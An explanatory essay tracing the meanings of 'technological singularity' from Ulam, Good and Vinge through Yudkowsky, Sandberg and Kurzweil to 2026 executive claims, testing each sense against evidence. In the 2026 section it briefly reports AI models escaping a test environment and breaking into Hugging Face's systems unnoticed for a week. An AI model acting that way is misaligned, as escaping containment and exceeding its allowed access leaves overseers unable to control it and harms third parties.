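# What "technological singularity" means, and how it differs from rapid but bounded technological change

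## What did "singularity" first mean when applied to technology?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which technology changes human life so deeply that life afterward bears little resemblance to life before. In most versions, the cause is the arrival of minds, usually artificial, that are more intelligent than human ones. The idea developed between the 1950s and the 1990s, mostly among mathematicians and science-fiction writers, and people now use the phrase for several distinct things, some of which involve no superhuman mind. Whether a given change would be a singularity or just a very large, fast change of a familiar kind therefore depends on who is using the word, and this disagreement goes back to the earliest sources.

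### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving as it does elsewhere, often because it has no value there. The standard example is 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks from 1 towards zero and is undefined at zero itself. Singularities involving infinity are the most familiar kind, but the absolute value of x also has one at zero, where its graph stays finite but has a sharp corner and therefore no definite slope.

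Physicists use the word for a place where a theory's equations give a result of this kind. *Introducing the black hole* (Ruffini and Wheeler, 1971) described stars that end in total gravitational collapse, beyond the reach of the ordinary laws of physics. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, the curvature of space and time grows without limit at the centre of such an object. Most physicists take this as a sign that the theory no longer works there, and they expect another theory to describe what happens.

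A black hole also has an event horizon, a surface surrounding the centre. Nothing that crosses it, including light, can come back out. A distant observer sees the early stages of the collapse but receives no signal from the later ones. A traveller who falls in crosses the horizon in a finite time. The horizon is therefore both a limit on what outsiders can know and a point of no return, but nothing there has to be infinite.

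Vernor Vinge, the writer who did most to attach the word to technology, later explained in notes for a conference talk that he had drawn on both mathematics and physics (Vinge, 2005). He described the mathematical sense as a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". From physics he took the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know or predict. His technological singularity never required any quantity to reach infinity, although some later versions do.

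### Von Neumann's remark

The earliest known use of "singularity" in connection with technology is one sentence in an obituary of John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and modern computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), his friend of 25 years, recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brought to human life. Ulam wrote that these appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them.

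Ulam's account is thin evidence for what von Neumann thought. Ulam gave no date for the conversation. In the preceding sentence he quoted von Neumann directly on the possibility that humanity might lose interest in science, but he paraphrased the remark about a singularity, so the word could be von Neumann's or his own. In a December 1957 letter to Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) called the text a preliminary draft written in haste to meet a deadline, though he expected to have time for changes.

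In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function approaches no single value, finite or infinite, but comes arbitrarily close to every value. Both men would have known this meaning. Ulam may have intended it, or he may have used "essential" just to mean "fundamental". The next page of the obituary gives the mathematical reading some support. There Ulam described von Neumann's forecasts of political events, which drew on a vast knowledge of history, as "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it was first defined, and a singularity is the sort of place where this can fail. But Ulam did not connect the two passages, so the evidence is weak.

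Ulam's sentence is about the pace of technical progress in general and doesn't mention thinking machines or minds greater than human ones. It also doesn't mention forecasting, and people can foresee the end of a way of life. In a 2001 magazine interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge credits von Neumann with the view that progress would make the future unknowable, which goes somewhat further than Ulam's words.

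### Good's intelligence explosion

The second strand supplied a mechanism. In 1951, Alan Turing suggested that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes the passage in a timeline of early ideas. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described an explosion of machine ability in a 1959 lecture. The version of his argument that lasted appeared in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

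Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design machines better than itself or any other machine people had made. Its successors could do the same, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century, but no one did.

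The first step of this argument is fairly secure, since a machine that is better at design than the people who designed it should be able to improve on their work. But an explosion also requires each new machine to quickly find further improvements of a worthwhile size. In his short statement, Good gives no reason why these gains should not shrink, and much of the later dispute over diminishing returns is about this second step.

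Three common terms come from Good's passage. A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly all intellectual work, which is a slightly looser standard than Good's. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability caused by recursive self-improvement. The loop can exist without an explosion. If each round took longer and gained less than the last, AI systems would still improve their successors, but slowly.

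Good did not use the word "singularity" in his argument, nor did he claim that history would become unpredictable. He came close to that claim only once, in his abstract, where he wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He was admitting that he could not predict their engineering. He was more confident about the first ultraintelligent machine, which he expected to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and to behave in ways that his own theory of the brain could partly explain.

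### Vinge's wall across the future

Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He reasoned that once a machine as intelligent as a human existed, the creative drive would soon come from somewhere other than people, and the results would in some sense be unknowable.

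Vinge put the idea into print in *Omni*, a popular science magazine, in January 1983. In the passage reproduced by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a turning point as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", and people would no longer be able to understand the world. The comparison mixes up two features of a black hole. The knotted space-time is the singularity at the centre, but the event horizon is what keeps an outsider from seeing it. Vinge was plainly interested in the fact that one cannot see in. He also complained, as a writer himself, that an author who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

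The fuller statement came ten years later. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
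- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The interfaces between people and computers become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only the first of these routes is artificial intelligence in the ordinary sense. Vinge grouped computer networks and human-computer interfaces under the name intelligence amplification. He thought this was very likely much easier than building a mind from scratch, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. Having several routes made him more confident that one would succeed.

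Vinge based his dates on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. The first three routes largely depended on it, and he later added that the biological route does too, indirectly. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for the previous thirty. To avoid the same charge, Vinge gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030. He attached no probability to this range. He also reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop expected computers to match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to his own range. A minority there believed that the hardware might fall short by a factor of ten billion, and Vinge conceded that in that case the singularity might never come.

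Vinge argued that greater-than-human intelligence would make progress much faster, and that this progress would include creating still more intelligent entities on a still shorter timescale. He acknowledged that this was Good's loop. He supported the argument with an analogy from evolution. Animals adapt at about the speed of natural selection, which tests each variation in the real world. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would be as different from humans as humans are from other animals.

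Vinge therefore used the name "singularity" in the symposium paper for the moment when "our models must be discarded" and a different reality takes over. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly changed version for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, has "our old models" instead. His main example was again science-fiction writers, especially those who try to work out in detail what technology may do. He reported that they increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place incomprehensible civilisations millions of years ahead, but now, even with their most careful extrapolations, they reached the unknowable within a few decades. The writers' reported difficulty does not by itself prove that forecasting must fail.

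In the essay, Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind running very fast. "Strong superhumanity" is a difference in kind, which he found hard to describe precisely. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years' worth of thought. He believed that most speculation at the time considered only weak superhumanity, and that strong superhumanity was the better guide to the world after the singularity. So even he did not think that world was entirely beyond conjecture.

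### Where the three claims come apart

Vinge's essay quotes both Ulam and Good, but the three accounts are logically separate. If human researchers with ordinary tools produced a century of such rapid invention that work, family and government all took new forms, that would fit Ulam's sentence but neither of the other accounts. If AI systems improved one another along a path that analysts could chart well in advance, Good's intelligence explosion would occur without the barrier to prediction that Vinge describes. Vinge's definition could also apply without Good's mechanism. Biologically enhanced people might pursue plans that no unenhanced person could anticipate, without any machine having designed another machine. This would create what can be called a prediction horizon, a point in time beyond which people cannot usefully forecast because minds greater than theirs shape events.

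Vinge was aware of at least one of these differences. He noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, and replied, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without it, he wrote, there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He was referring to the biologist Gunther Stent, whose 1969 book foresaw a golden age that was also the end of progress. By Vinge's standard, limitless cheap energy and a cure for every disease would not be a singularity if ordinary human minds invented them and no greater mind resulted. In his 2005 notes, Vinge compared the singularity with the printing press, agriculture and fire, and again listed von Neumann's notion of incomprehensibly rapid progress separately. He thought the closest analogy was perhaps the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom.

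## How many different things does the word mean now?

Vinge tied the word to superhuman minds, but later writers used it for many other claims. Many of the definitions collected in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) overlap. Two earlier attempts sorted the meanings by what they claim about the world, and the resulting lists are shorter and easier to use.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

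Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, complained that people were mixing together three separate ideas, which he called accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. He gave each a modest "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim".

The core claim of accelerating change is that technological change feeds on itself and speeds up. It implies that people underestimate future change, because they tend to expect about as much as they have already seen in their own lives. The strong claim adds that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, which grow by a constant percentage per unit of time. If so, forecasters could predict fairly precisely when a technology such as human-level AI will arrive.

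The event horizon school, which Yudkowsky credits to Vinge, starts from the fact that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far. Its core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and that the resulting future will differ in kind from the present. Its strong claim is that nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do without being at least as intelligent, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable. Vinge did not go quite this far, since he was willing to guess at some features of the world after the singularity.

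The core claim of the intelligence explosion school is Good's loop, in which improved minds improve themselves further. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and that the loop produces superintelligence before it meets any physical limit. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. If 100 improvements led to 90 more, and those to 81, the series would fade out after about 1,000 in total. If 100 led to 110, and those to 121, it would keep growing until something outside the loop stopped it.

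Yudkowsky thought that the three core claims support one another, but that the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example was a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. The forecaster assumes that people can predict a world shaped by greater minds, which is impossible under the strong event horizon claim. The forecaster also assumes that progress will keep its old pace, but under the strong intelligence explosion claim it will speed up once it depends on transistors instead of human neurons.

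The other two strong claims also conflict, though Yudkowsky did not spell this out. Predicting that a feedback loop will run all the way to superintelligence means forecasting events that superhuman minds direct, which the other claim holds to be unpredictable. This conflict is milder because the forecast covers only how capable those minds become, not what they do.

Evidence for one school can therefore count against another. If AI stayed on its old trend line for twenty years after passing the human level, that would support the accelerating change school and seriously weaken the case for an intelligence explosion.

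### Sandberg's nine senses

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, divided the meanings more finely so that he could match each one with mathematical models of growth. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine senses, though it treats ideas close to Yudkowsky's three schools as the major groups. It separates technology that speeds up its own development from the narrower case of intelligence that improves itself, and it separates the intelligence explosion from the emergence of superintelligence. In one of Sandberg's models, machine intelligence rises at a constant rate and passes the human level without accelerating.

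Four of his senses fall outside the three schools:

- **Phase transition:** the world shifts to a new form of organisation, for example because artificial minds succeed humanity or because humanity becomes a kind of super-organism.
- **Complexity disaster:** a society becomes more interconnected, which brings larger gains but also more instability, until a crisis forces it to work differently.
- **Inflexion point:** technology or the economy follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the point where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down.
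- **Infinite progress:** the rate of progress in some field becomes infinite at a finite date.

Yudkowsky had already dismissed the idea of defining the singularity as an inflexion point. An old guide to the Extropian movement, a group of technological optimists, defined it as the time when technological development is fastest, and he objected that this came with no argument for why the moment would matter. Growth also slows after an inflexion point, which is the reverse of what most people who use the word expect.

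Whether a singularity has already happened depends on which sense of the word is meant. The economist Robin Hanson modelled two million years of world output as a series of growth modes based on hunting, farming and industry. Sandberg counts the rapid shifts between these modes as past singularities in the phase-transition sense. Another model in his survey puts the midpoint of progress in physics at 1925, so a singularity in the inflexion-point sense would have happened in that science a century ago. Sandberg thought that few people, if any, considered a singularity in the sense of infinite progress plausible.

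The philosopher of mind David Chalmers distinguished three senses in *The Singularity* (2016). In the loose sense, ever more rapid technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the moderate "core" sense, which he used for the rest of the paper, an intelligence explosion occurs through Good's loop. In the very strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. The loose sense combines two of Yudkowsky's schools, and the core sense matches the third.

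### Kurzweil's law and the year 2045

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the word with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He based his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In Sandberg's summary, an evolutionary process, whether biological or technological, uses the methods produced at one stage to create the next, so progress speeds up. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it, which adds a second layer of growth. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches a limit, but Kurzweil expects a new method to replace it each time, so that overall progress keeps accelerating.

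In the model behind this, technology advances at a speed V proportional to the world's knowledge W, and knowledge grows in proportion to V, so knowledge has a constant percentage growth rate. Kurzweil then adds the resources N that people devote to computing, which he assumes grow exponentially, and makes the growth of knowledge proportional to V times N. The percentage growth rate of knowledge then rises with N. If N doubled every ten years, for example, knowledge that grew by 2% a year at first would grow by 4% a year after ten years and by 8% after twenty. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. It is faster than any ordinary exponential, but knowledge is still finite at every date.

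Sandberg found it odd that Kurzweil's model has computing resources grow at their own steady rate, since more knowledge should presumably make the economy richer and so increase those resources. With any such feedback, the model would reach infinity at a finite date.

Kurzweil did not want that result, and in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec he argued for slower growth by analogy with a computer network. If each of n users gets a value proportional to the logarithm of n, the whole network's value is proportional to n times log n, which rises too slowly to produce a singularity in the mathematical sense. His underlying reason, quoted in Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), was that it is hard to see how infinite knowledge could come "from a finite world". Kurzweil therefore thought a mathematical singularity unlikely, although he is the person most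 closely associated with the technological singularity. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, is unsure whether anyone in the field believes that a real quantity will reach infinity.

Shivam's *AI singularity explained* gives Kurzweil's best-known dates as about 2029 for human-level machine intelligence and about 2045 for a merging of human and machine intelligence. LessWrong, a discussion site where many early writers on AI risk published, lists 2045 as his date for the singularity itself. The smooth curve Kurzweil describes has no abrupt change in 2045 or any other year, so the date depends on which threshold he thinks matters. Someone who accepted the curve could choose a different threshold.

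The historical evidence for the curve is also disputed. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, collected turning points in evolution and history. He found that an S-shaped curve fitted them best, with the present about halfway up. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major shifts was doubling every decade. Sandberg warned that such data sets are small and easy to cherry-pick, and that recent events seem more dramatic because people remember them better.

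The merger of people and machines adds a tenth sense to Sandberg's nine. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Kurzweil described putting language and purpose into machines as "a way of us expanding who we are" and presented it as a continuation of what people have always done. Such a merger could happen without any machine surpassing people on its own.

### What would count as evidence

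The table lists Sandberg's nine senses and the merger. The last two columns concern the claim that the singularity, in each sense, is already here. In *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, Sandberg (2011) suggested one general sign, a feedback loop with increasing returns, in which doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. The other tests follow from the definitions.

| Sense | What it claims | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
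|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows at least exponentially and changes the economy and society with it | Steady or rising percentage growth across many technologies, with matching social change | A lasting fall in growth rates across many fields |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of further technology | Developers with the new tools finish comparable work sooner | The new tools save no development time |
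| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems build still smarter ones in a strong feedback loop | AI systems design their successors, and each round brings similar gains in less time | Gains shrink or rounds lengthen even though AI does the research |
| Superintelligence | A mind exists that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work | One system clearly beats leading specialists in almost every field | The best people still win in many important fields |
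| Prediction horizon | People cannot usefully forecast, because greater minds shape events | Good forecasters lose their edge over guesswork, and the cause is what AI systems decide | Forecasts of AI and its effects stay useful |
| Phase transition | A new form of organisation replaces the present one | Artificial minds or a new collective entity take over the main decisions | People and their institutions still make those decisions |
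| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection ends in a crisis, after which society works differently | System-wide crises become larger and more frequent, and old patterns do not return | Failures stay local while interconnection grows |
| Inflexion point | Growth passes its fastest point and starts to slow | Yearly gains peak and then fall for a long time | Yearly gains keep getting larger |
| Infinite progress | Progress becomes infinitely fast at a finite date | No measurement could show this directly; data could only fit such a curve more and more closely | The date passes and progress is still finite |
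| Merger | People join with AI through brain interfaces and become much more intelligent | Users of implants far outperform other people in intellectual work | Implants restore lost abilities but do not raise general intelligence |

### The declarations of 2026

Several heads of AI companies used the word in 2026. On 20 May, after a Google conference, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity" and described current progress in AI agents as a dress rehearsal, according to Shivam.

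In July Elon Musk wrote on X, "We are in the Singularity." Shivam's copy of the post is dated 22 July. A fuller version in *מאסק ואלטמן*, from the Israeli news site Srugim, has Musk also writing that AI was already superhuman in many fields. Srugim places the post a few days after the remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but the date on Shivam's copy is three days before the release of Altman's interview.

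That interview came out on Saturday 25 July on the podcast *Relentless*. "We're now, like, in the singularity," Altman said, as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). He said he had been waiting for this his whole life and expected it to be "hugely positive". A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

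Altman had been more careful in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity". In the passages Shivam quotes, Altman described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from an AI system that updates its own code completely autonomously.

Reporters added definitions that Altman's quoted words do not contain. ABC News described the singularity as the point where AI can improve itself. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* described it as the point where people can no longer keep up with that improvement, and Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* as a threshold beyond which people cannot predict how the technology will advance. Shivam also counts Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, among the leaders who used the word, but the remark he cites is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI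 with human-level ability in all areas. Huang said in March that AGI had effectively arrived. The Week reports that he dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up".

### How the statements fare against each sense

Hassabis made the weakest claim. If humanity is in the foothills, the mountain is still ahead, so he did not claim that superintelligence, an intelligence explosion, a prediction horizon, a phase transition or a merger had arrived. His statement is compatible with accelerating change and self-improving technology, since both can be under way long before any such event. It is hard to reconcile with the inflexion point, because a climb gets steeper after the foothills. It is irrelevant to a complexity disaster or infinite progress. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, wrote in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that "foothills"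 was the safer word.

Musk and Altman claimed that the singularity had arrived, and their claim is strongest if the word means accelerating change. METR, a non-profit organisation, measures the longest tasks that AI agents can complete at least half the time, with length defined as the time a human would need. In the figures that Shivam reports, this length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026, or between seven and eight doublings in about two years. That is very fast, but it is one measure of one technology, and this definition also requires change across the economy and society.

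Rapid growth also does not show that the present is a special moment. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that an exponential curve looks steep ahead and flat behind from every point on it. If something doubles every year, each year's gain equals everything achieved before it.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, rejected this first sense when he said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." He told Popular Science that his own definition requires machines to take over science and engineering, so that people can no longer keep up. He already sees a small version of this in AI research, where he says an expert no longer knows the state of the art.

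The statements also hold if the word means self-improving technology, because programmers now use AI to build AI. But Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age, and in computing since the first compilers. A singularity in this sense would not be new in 2026.

The intelligence explosion is the hardest case to judge. AI systems now do part of the work of AI development, and Anthropic, one of OpenAI's rivals, reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its own codebase as of May. TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) notes that writing most of a product's code is different from designing a successor, which also requires choices about architecture, training data and evaluation. In the University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet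 in the AI singularity* (2026), professors Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter accepted that models help to improve parts of their own systems, but argued that each improvement still belongs to a process that people start. The loop of self-improvement is therefore incomplete, though it may still speed up progress a great deal.

Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, was asked whether the singularity had arrived and replied, "No, and nor does Altman." He pointed out that Altman had recently expected AI to be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. If Altman meant an intelligence explosion, his podcast remark is hard to reconcile with that timetable. The 2025 essay is consistent with it, because a "larval" loop is by definition an early one.

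The philosopher Nick Bostrom took a position between Russell's and Altman's. He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but said that current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience while in use. In The Week's account, he compared them to a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. He also compared the singularity to falling into a black hole, where a traveller crosses the horizon without noticing. If this comparison is right, the ordinariness of daily life is not evidence for or against Altman's claim, but researchers can check whether AI systems learn continually.

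Musk's evidence does not meet the definition of superintelligence, because a system can be superhuman in many fields and still be worse than experts in many others. Marcus returned to ten tasks he had listed for a bet about AGI, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and judged that AI could do at most two. Riemer and Peter doubt that there is a single scale of intelligence on which machines could overtake people. They may be right, but a system that beat the best people at every task would surpass them on any scale.

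Altman's other comments suggest that he doesn't mean a prediction horizon. He forecast a very good outcome and, according to Srugim, expected AI to automate 30% to 40% of human tasks and cause the largest economic revolution since the industrial revolution. Someone who thought the future had become unforeseeable would have no basis for such figures. The comparison with the industrial revolution also suggests a very large change of a kind that has happened before.

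A phase transition would require AI systems to take over important decisions from people. James Barrat, an author who has long warned about the dangers of AI, came closest to claiming this. Of the people whose replies Shivam reports, only Barrat agreed with Altman, and he cited the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that AI had "slipped from our control". Marcus answered this kind of argument by saying that a person at OpenAI had launched the test, that ordinary safeguards would have prevented the attack, and that people can still switch AI systems off. TechCentral found that the incident supported both views. The agent was pursuing a goal that people had set, but nobody stopped it because nobody knew about it for about a week. This was a serious loss of control over particular systems, but it was far from a change in who runs society. Barrat and Altman also agreed on little beyond the word,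 since Barrat sees a danger and Altman expects an enormous benefit.

The other senses lend little support to Musk's and Altman's statements. A complexity disaster requires a general crisis, but the break-in affected only particular organisations. No one can confirm an inflexion point until growth has clearly slowed, and both men were talking about acceleration. Neither claimed infinite progress. Marcus wrote that "we are clearly not there yet" on a merger through brain-computer interfaces, and neither man's statement offers evidence that we are.

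### Why the meaning keeps shifting

The word has several meanings partly because it can suggest infinity, the breakdown of known laws or a horizon that no one can see past, and these images support different claims. In Kurzweil's version, as Fortune (2026) describes it, machines overtake people in an unmistakable break and progress becomes impossible to predict. In Bostrom's comparison, people might not notice the crossing. Fortune's description is an odd fit for Kurzweil, because Yudkowsky lists him among the advocates of the school that says people can predict technology with fair precision. Altman's version is almost impossible to refute. The transformation begins while life still seems normal and people remain in control, so, as Fortune points out, each new AI ability can count as another sign that it has arrived.

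Even critics who insist on one meaning tend to build it from several sources. In an article for the University of Sydney, Riemer and Peter wrote that the term "has a precise meaning" that Vinge gave it in 1993, namely machine intelligence that exceeds human intelligence and improves itself until people can no longer predict or control it. But only one of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence was AI in the ordinary sense, and another was the biological improvement of people. Shivam similarly writes that Good described the singularity in 1965, although Good's argument never used the word. A commenter on *FAI FAQ draft*, a proposed introduction to the subject, pointed out that Vinge's 1993 essay does not mention event horizons, although people often credit him with the image.

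There is also no agreed way to measure whether a singularity has arrived. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, told TechCentral that people are unlikely to recognise a clear threshold when it arrives, partly because much of the evidence will at first be held inside AI companies. Outsiders depend on what those companies disclose.

Books and institutions spread the word further. Kurzweil's bestseller linked it to exponential trends and to humans merging with machines. The Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, defined it as the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. Singularity University, a separate organisation, also used the word in its name. In a book chapter, the Singularity Institute's director, Muehlhauser (2012), wrote that people associated the term with several claims he would not defend. He declined to assume that Moore's law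 would continue or that technological trends would be exponential.

The institute dropped the word from its name in January 2013 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2013) explained that Singularity University had bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, the month before, and that the institute had agreed as part of the deal to change its name to avoid confusion between the two. Market research then favoured a general name. Researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", and they warned that its activities might change. MIRI added that the new name suited its shift towards technical research. It did not say that the word had lost its meaning, though the remark about a partisan-sounding name suggests that some researchers disliked the association.

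Publicity is another cause, and both Marcus and Crowcroft consider it the main one behind the 2026 declarations. Marcus noted that Musk had said much the same in January and, more or less, the year before, and that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the term. Crowcroft accused them of talking nonsense to keep the hype going and of deliberately confusing the singularity with AGI and with uploading human minds. Neither offered direct evidence of motive, and the executives may well believe what they said. But an undefined claim carries little risk for the person making it, because no event can clearly prove it wrong.

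Publishers also benefit from the word. Fortune's November 2026 feature is part of a package called "Welcome to the Singularity" and quotes six people on whether AI can be good, whether people should merge with it and whether it will become conscious. None of the quotations contains the word "singularity."

### The case for a broad term

The loose usage has a reasonable defence. Sandberg saw a common theme in the early sources, which is that accelerating technology leads to a rapid transition that challenges the current human condition. He also thought that several of the events people call a singularity would probably occur in parallel. If AI systems did improve one another very quickly, superintelligence, faster growth and much less reliable forecasts might all follow within a short time. A single name for all of them would then be convenient, particularly for people who expect something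 of the kind but don't know which part will come first. Chalmers also defended the name, although he used it only in his core sense. He accepted that an intelligence explosion might not be a singularity in the strict mathematical or physical sense, but thought it similar enough for the name to be fairly appropriate.

A broad term can also keep attention on early signs that a strict definition would leave out. Robert Szczerba, a technology executive quoted in The Week, found no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control, but allowed that a "gentler singularity" might be under way. He argued that the current state of AI already raises the question of who controls increasingly autonomous systems. A slow start would not rule out an explosion later. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, cited by the educational site AISafety.info, predicts a gradual transition to superintelligence and still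 considers an intelligence explosion very likely.

The same site reports that researchers who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, no longer use "singularity" much. More specific terms make it easier to disagree about something definite. For example, TechCentral's two South African experts both accept recursive self-improvement as the test of whether the singularity has started. Steven Boykey Sidley, an investor and writer, believes it has, while Rosman would not confidently say so. Sidley's case depends on his forecast that Claude will design and write the next version of Claude with only marginal human oversight. People with access to Anthropic's records could check whether that happens.

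## Does prediction fail once machines outthink people?

The prediction horizon is the sense of "singularity" closest to Vinge's own, and it depends on an argument about what people can know. Vinge never set this argument out in steps. In its strongest form, which Yudkowsky lists as the bold claim of the event horizon school, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Once minds greater than human ones exist, their decisions will drive the most important events.
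2. To predict what a mind will do, a forecaster must be at least as intelligent as that mind.
3. People will not be as intelligent as those minds.
4. Therefore, people will not be able to predict the most important events.

The best-known debate on Vinge's idea took place in 1998. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson says that he invited 34 people to comment, 13 did, and Vinge replied to them. An open discussion followed on the Extropians' mailing list from 6 to 20 September. A 2013 book chapter of the same title (Brin, Broderick and colleagues) presents comments by eight of the participants.

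Unless people enhance their own intelligence, they will almost by definition be less intelligent than greater-than-human minds. They might use one advanced AI system to predict another, but they would have to trust a forecast they could not fully check.

It is less certain that greater minds will drive events. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued in the 1998 debate that very intelligent beings may have no wish to run everything, and noted that Richard Feynman never ran for president. Max More, a philosopher, thought that a superintelligence would need money and other people's cooperation, and would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations. These doubts are reasonable, but greater minds could make the future hard to foresee with substantial influence rather than complete control. This argument depends mostly on the premise that only an equal can predict what a mind will do.

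### What a weak chess player can foresee

Yudkowsky illustrates the premise with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He writes that you must play at Deep Blue's level to know where it would move. This follows because anyone who could name its move in every position could play those moves and be as strong as Deep Blue. A weak player could name them only by consulting a copy of the program.

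The proof rules out only complete and exact prediction. A weak player can still predict some of the program's moves, for instance when the program is in check and has one legal reply. More importantly, the weak player can predict that the program will win.

The result of a chess game becomes easier to predict as the gap in skill widens, even though the stronger program's moves are harder to guess. In the Elo system, the standard method of rating chess players, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives about 0.99.

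So the premise is true of a mind's exact actions but false of some of their results. The argument works only if the premise is true of both, because the conclusion is about events in general.

Chess is unusually easy to forecast, however, because the weak player knows the program's goal, the rules never change, and a game can end in only three ways. Someone facing a superintelligence might know only that it would probably achieve its goals. Without knowing what those goals were, they could not say much about the future.

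### Actions, outcomes, constraints and dates

The argument is strongest for a greater mind's particular actions, such as the design it chooses or the order in which it carries out a plan. Forecasts of outcomes need less detail but usually require knowledge of the mind's goals, though some very general ones don't. For example, Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* argues that people can reasonably expect superintelligent beings to have intentions that humans can't now conceive of, and can therefore expect profound changes without knowing what they will be.

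Constraints are safer to predict, because a forecaster can identify what no mind can do without knowing how any mind thinks. The laws of physics are the obvious source of such limits, and Nielsen added mathematics. He gave the example of Succinct Circuit Value, a problem that computer scientists have proved no ordinary or quantum computer can solve efficiently. An AI system would face the same limit, however intelligent it was. In his reply, Vinge recalled once suggesting that any goal a human could state and objectively measure might be attainable after the singularity. He accepted that Nielsen had good examples of clear goals that are unattainable.

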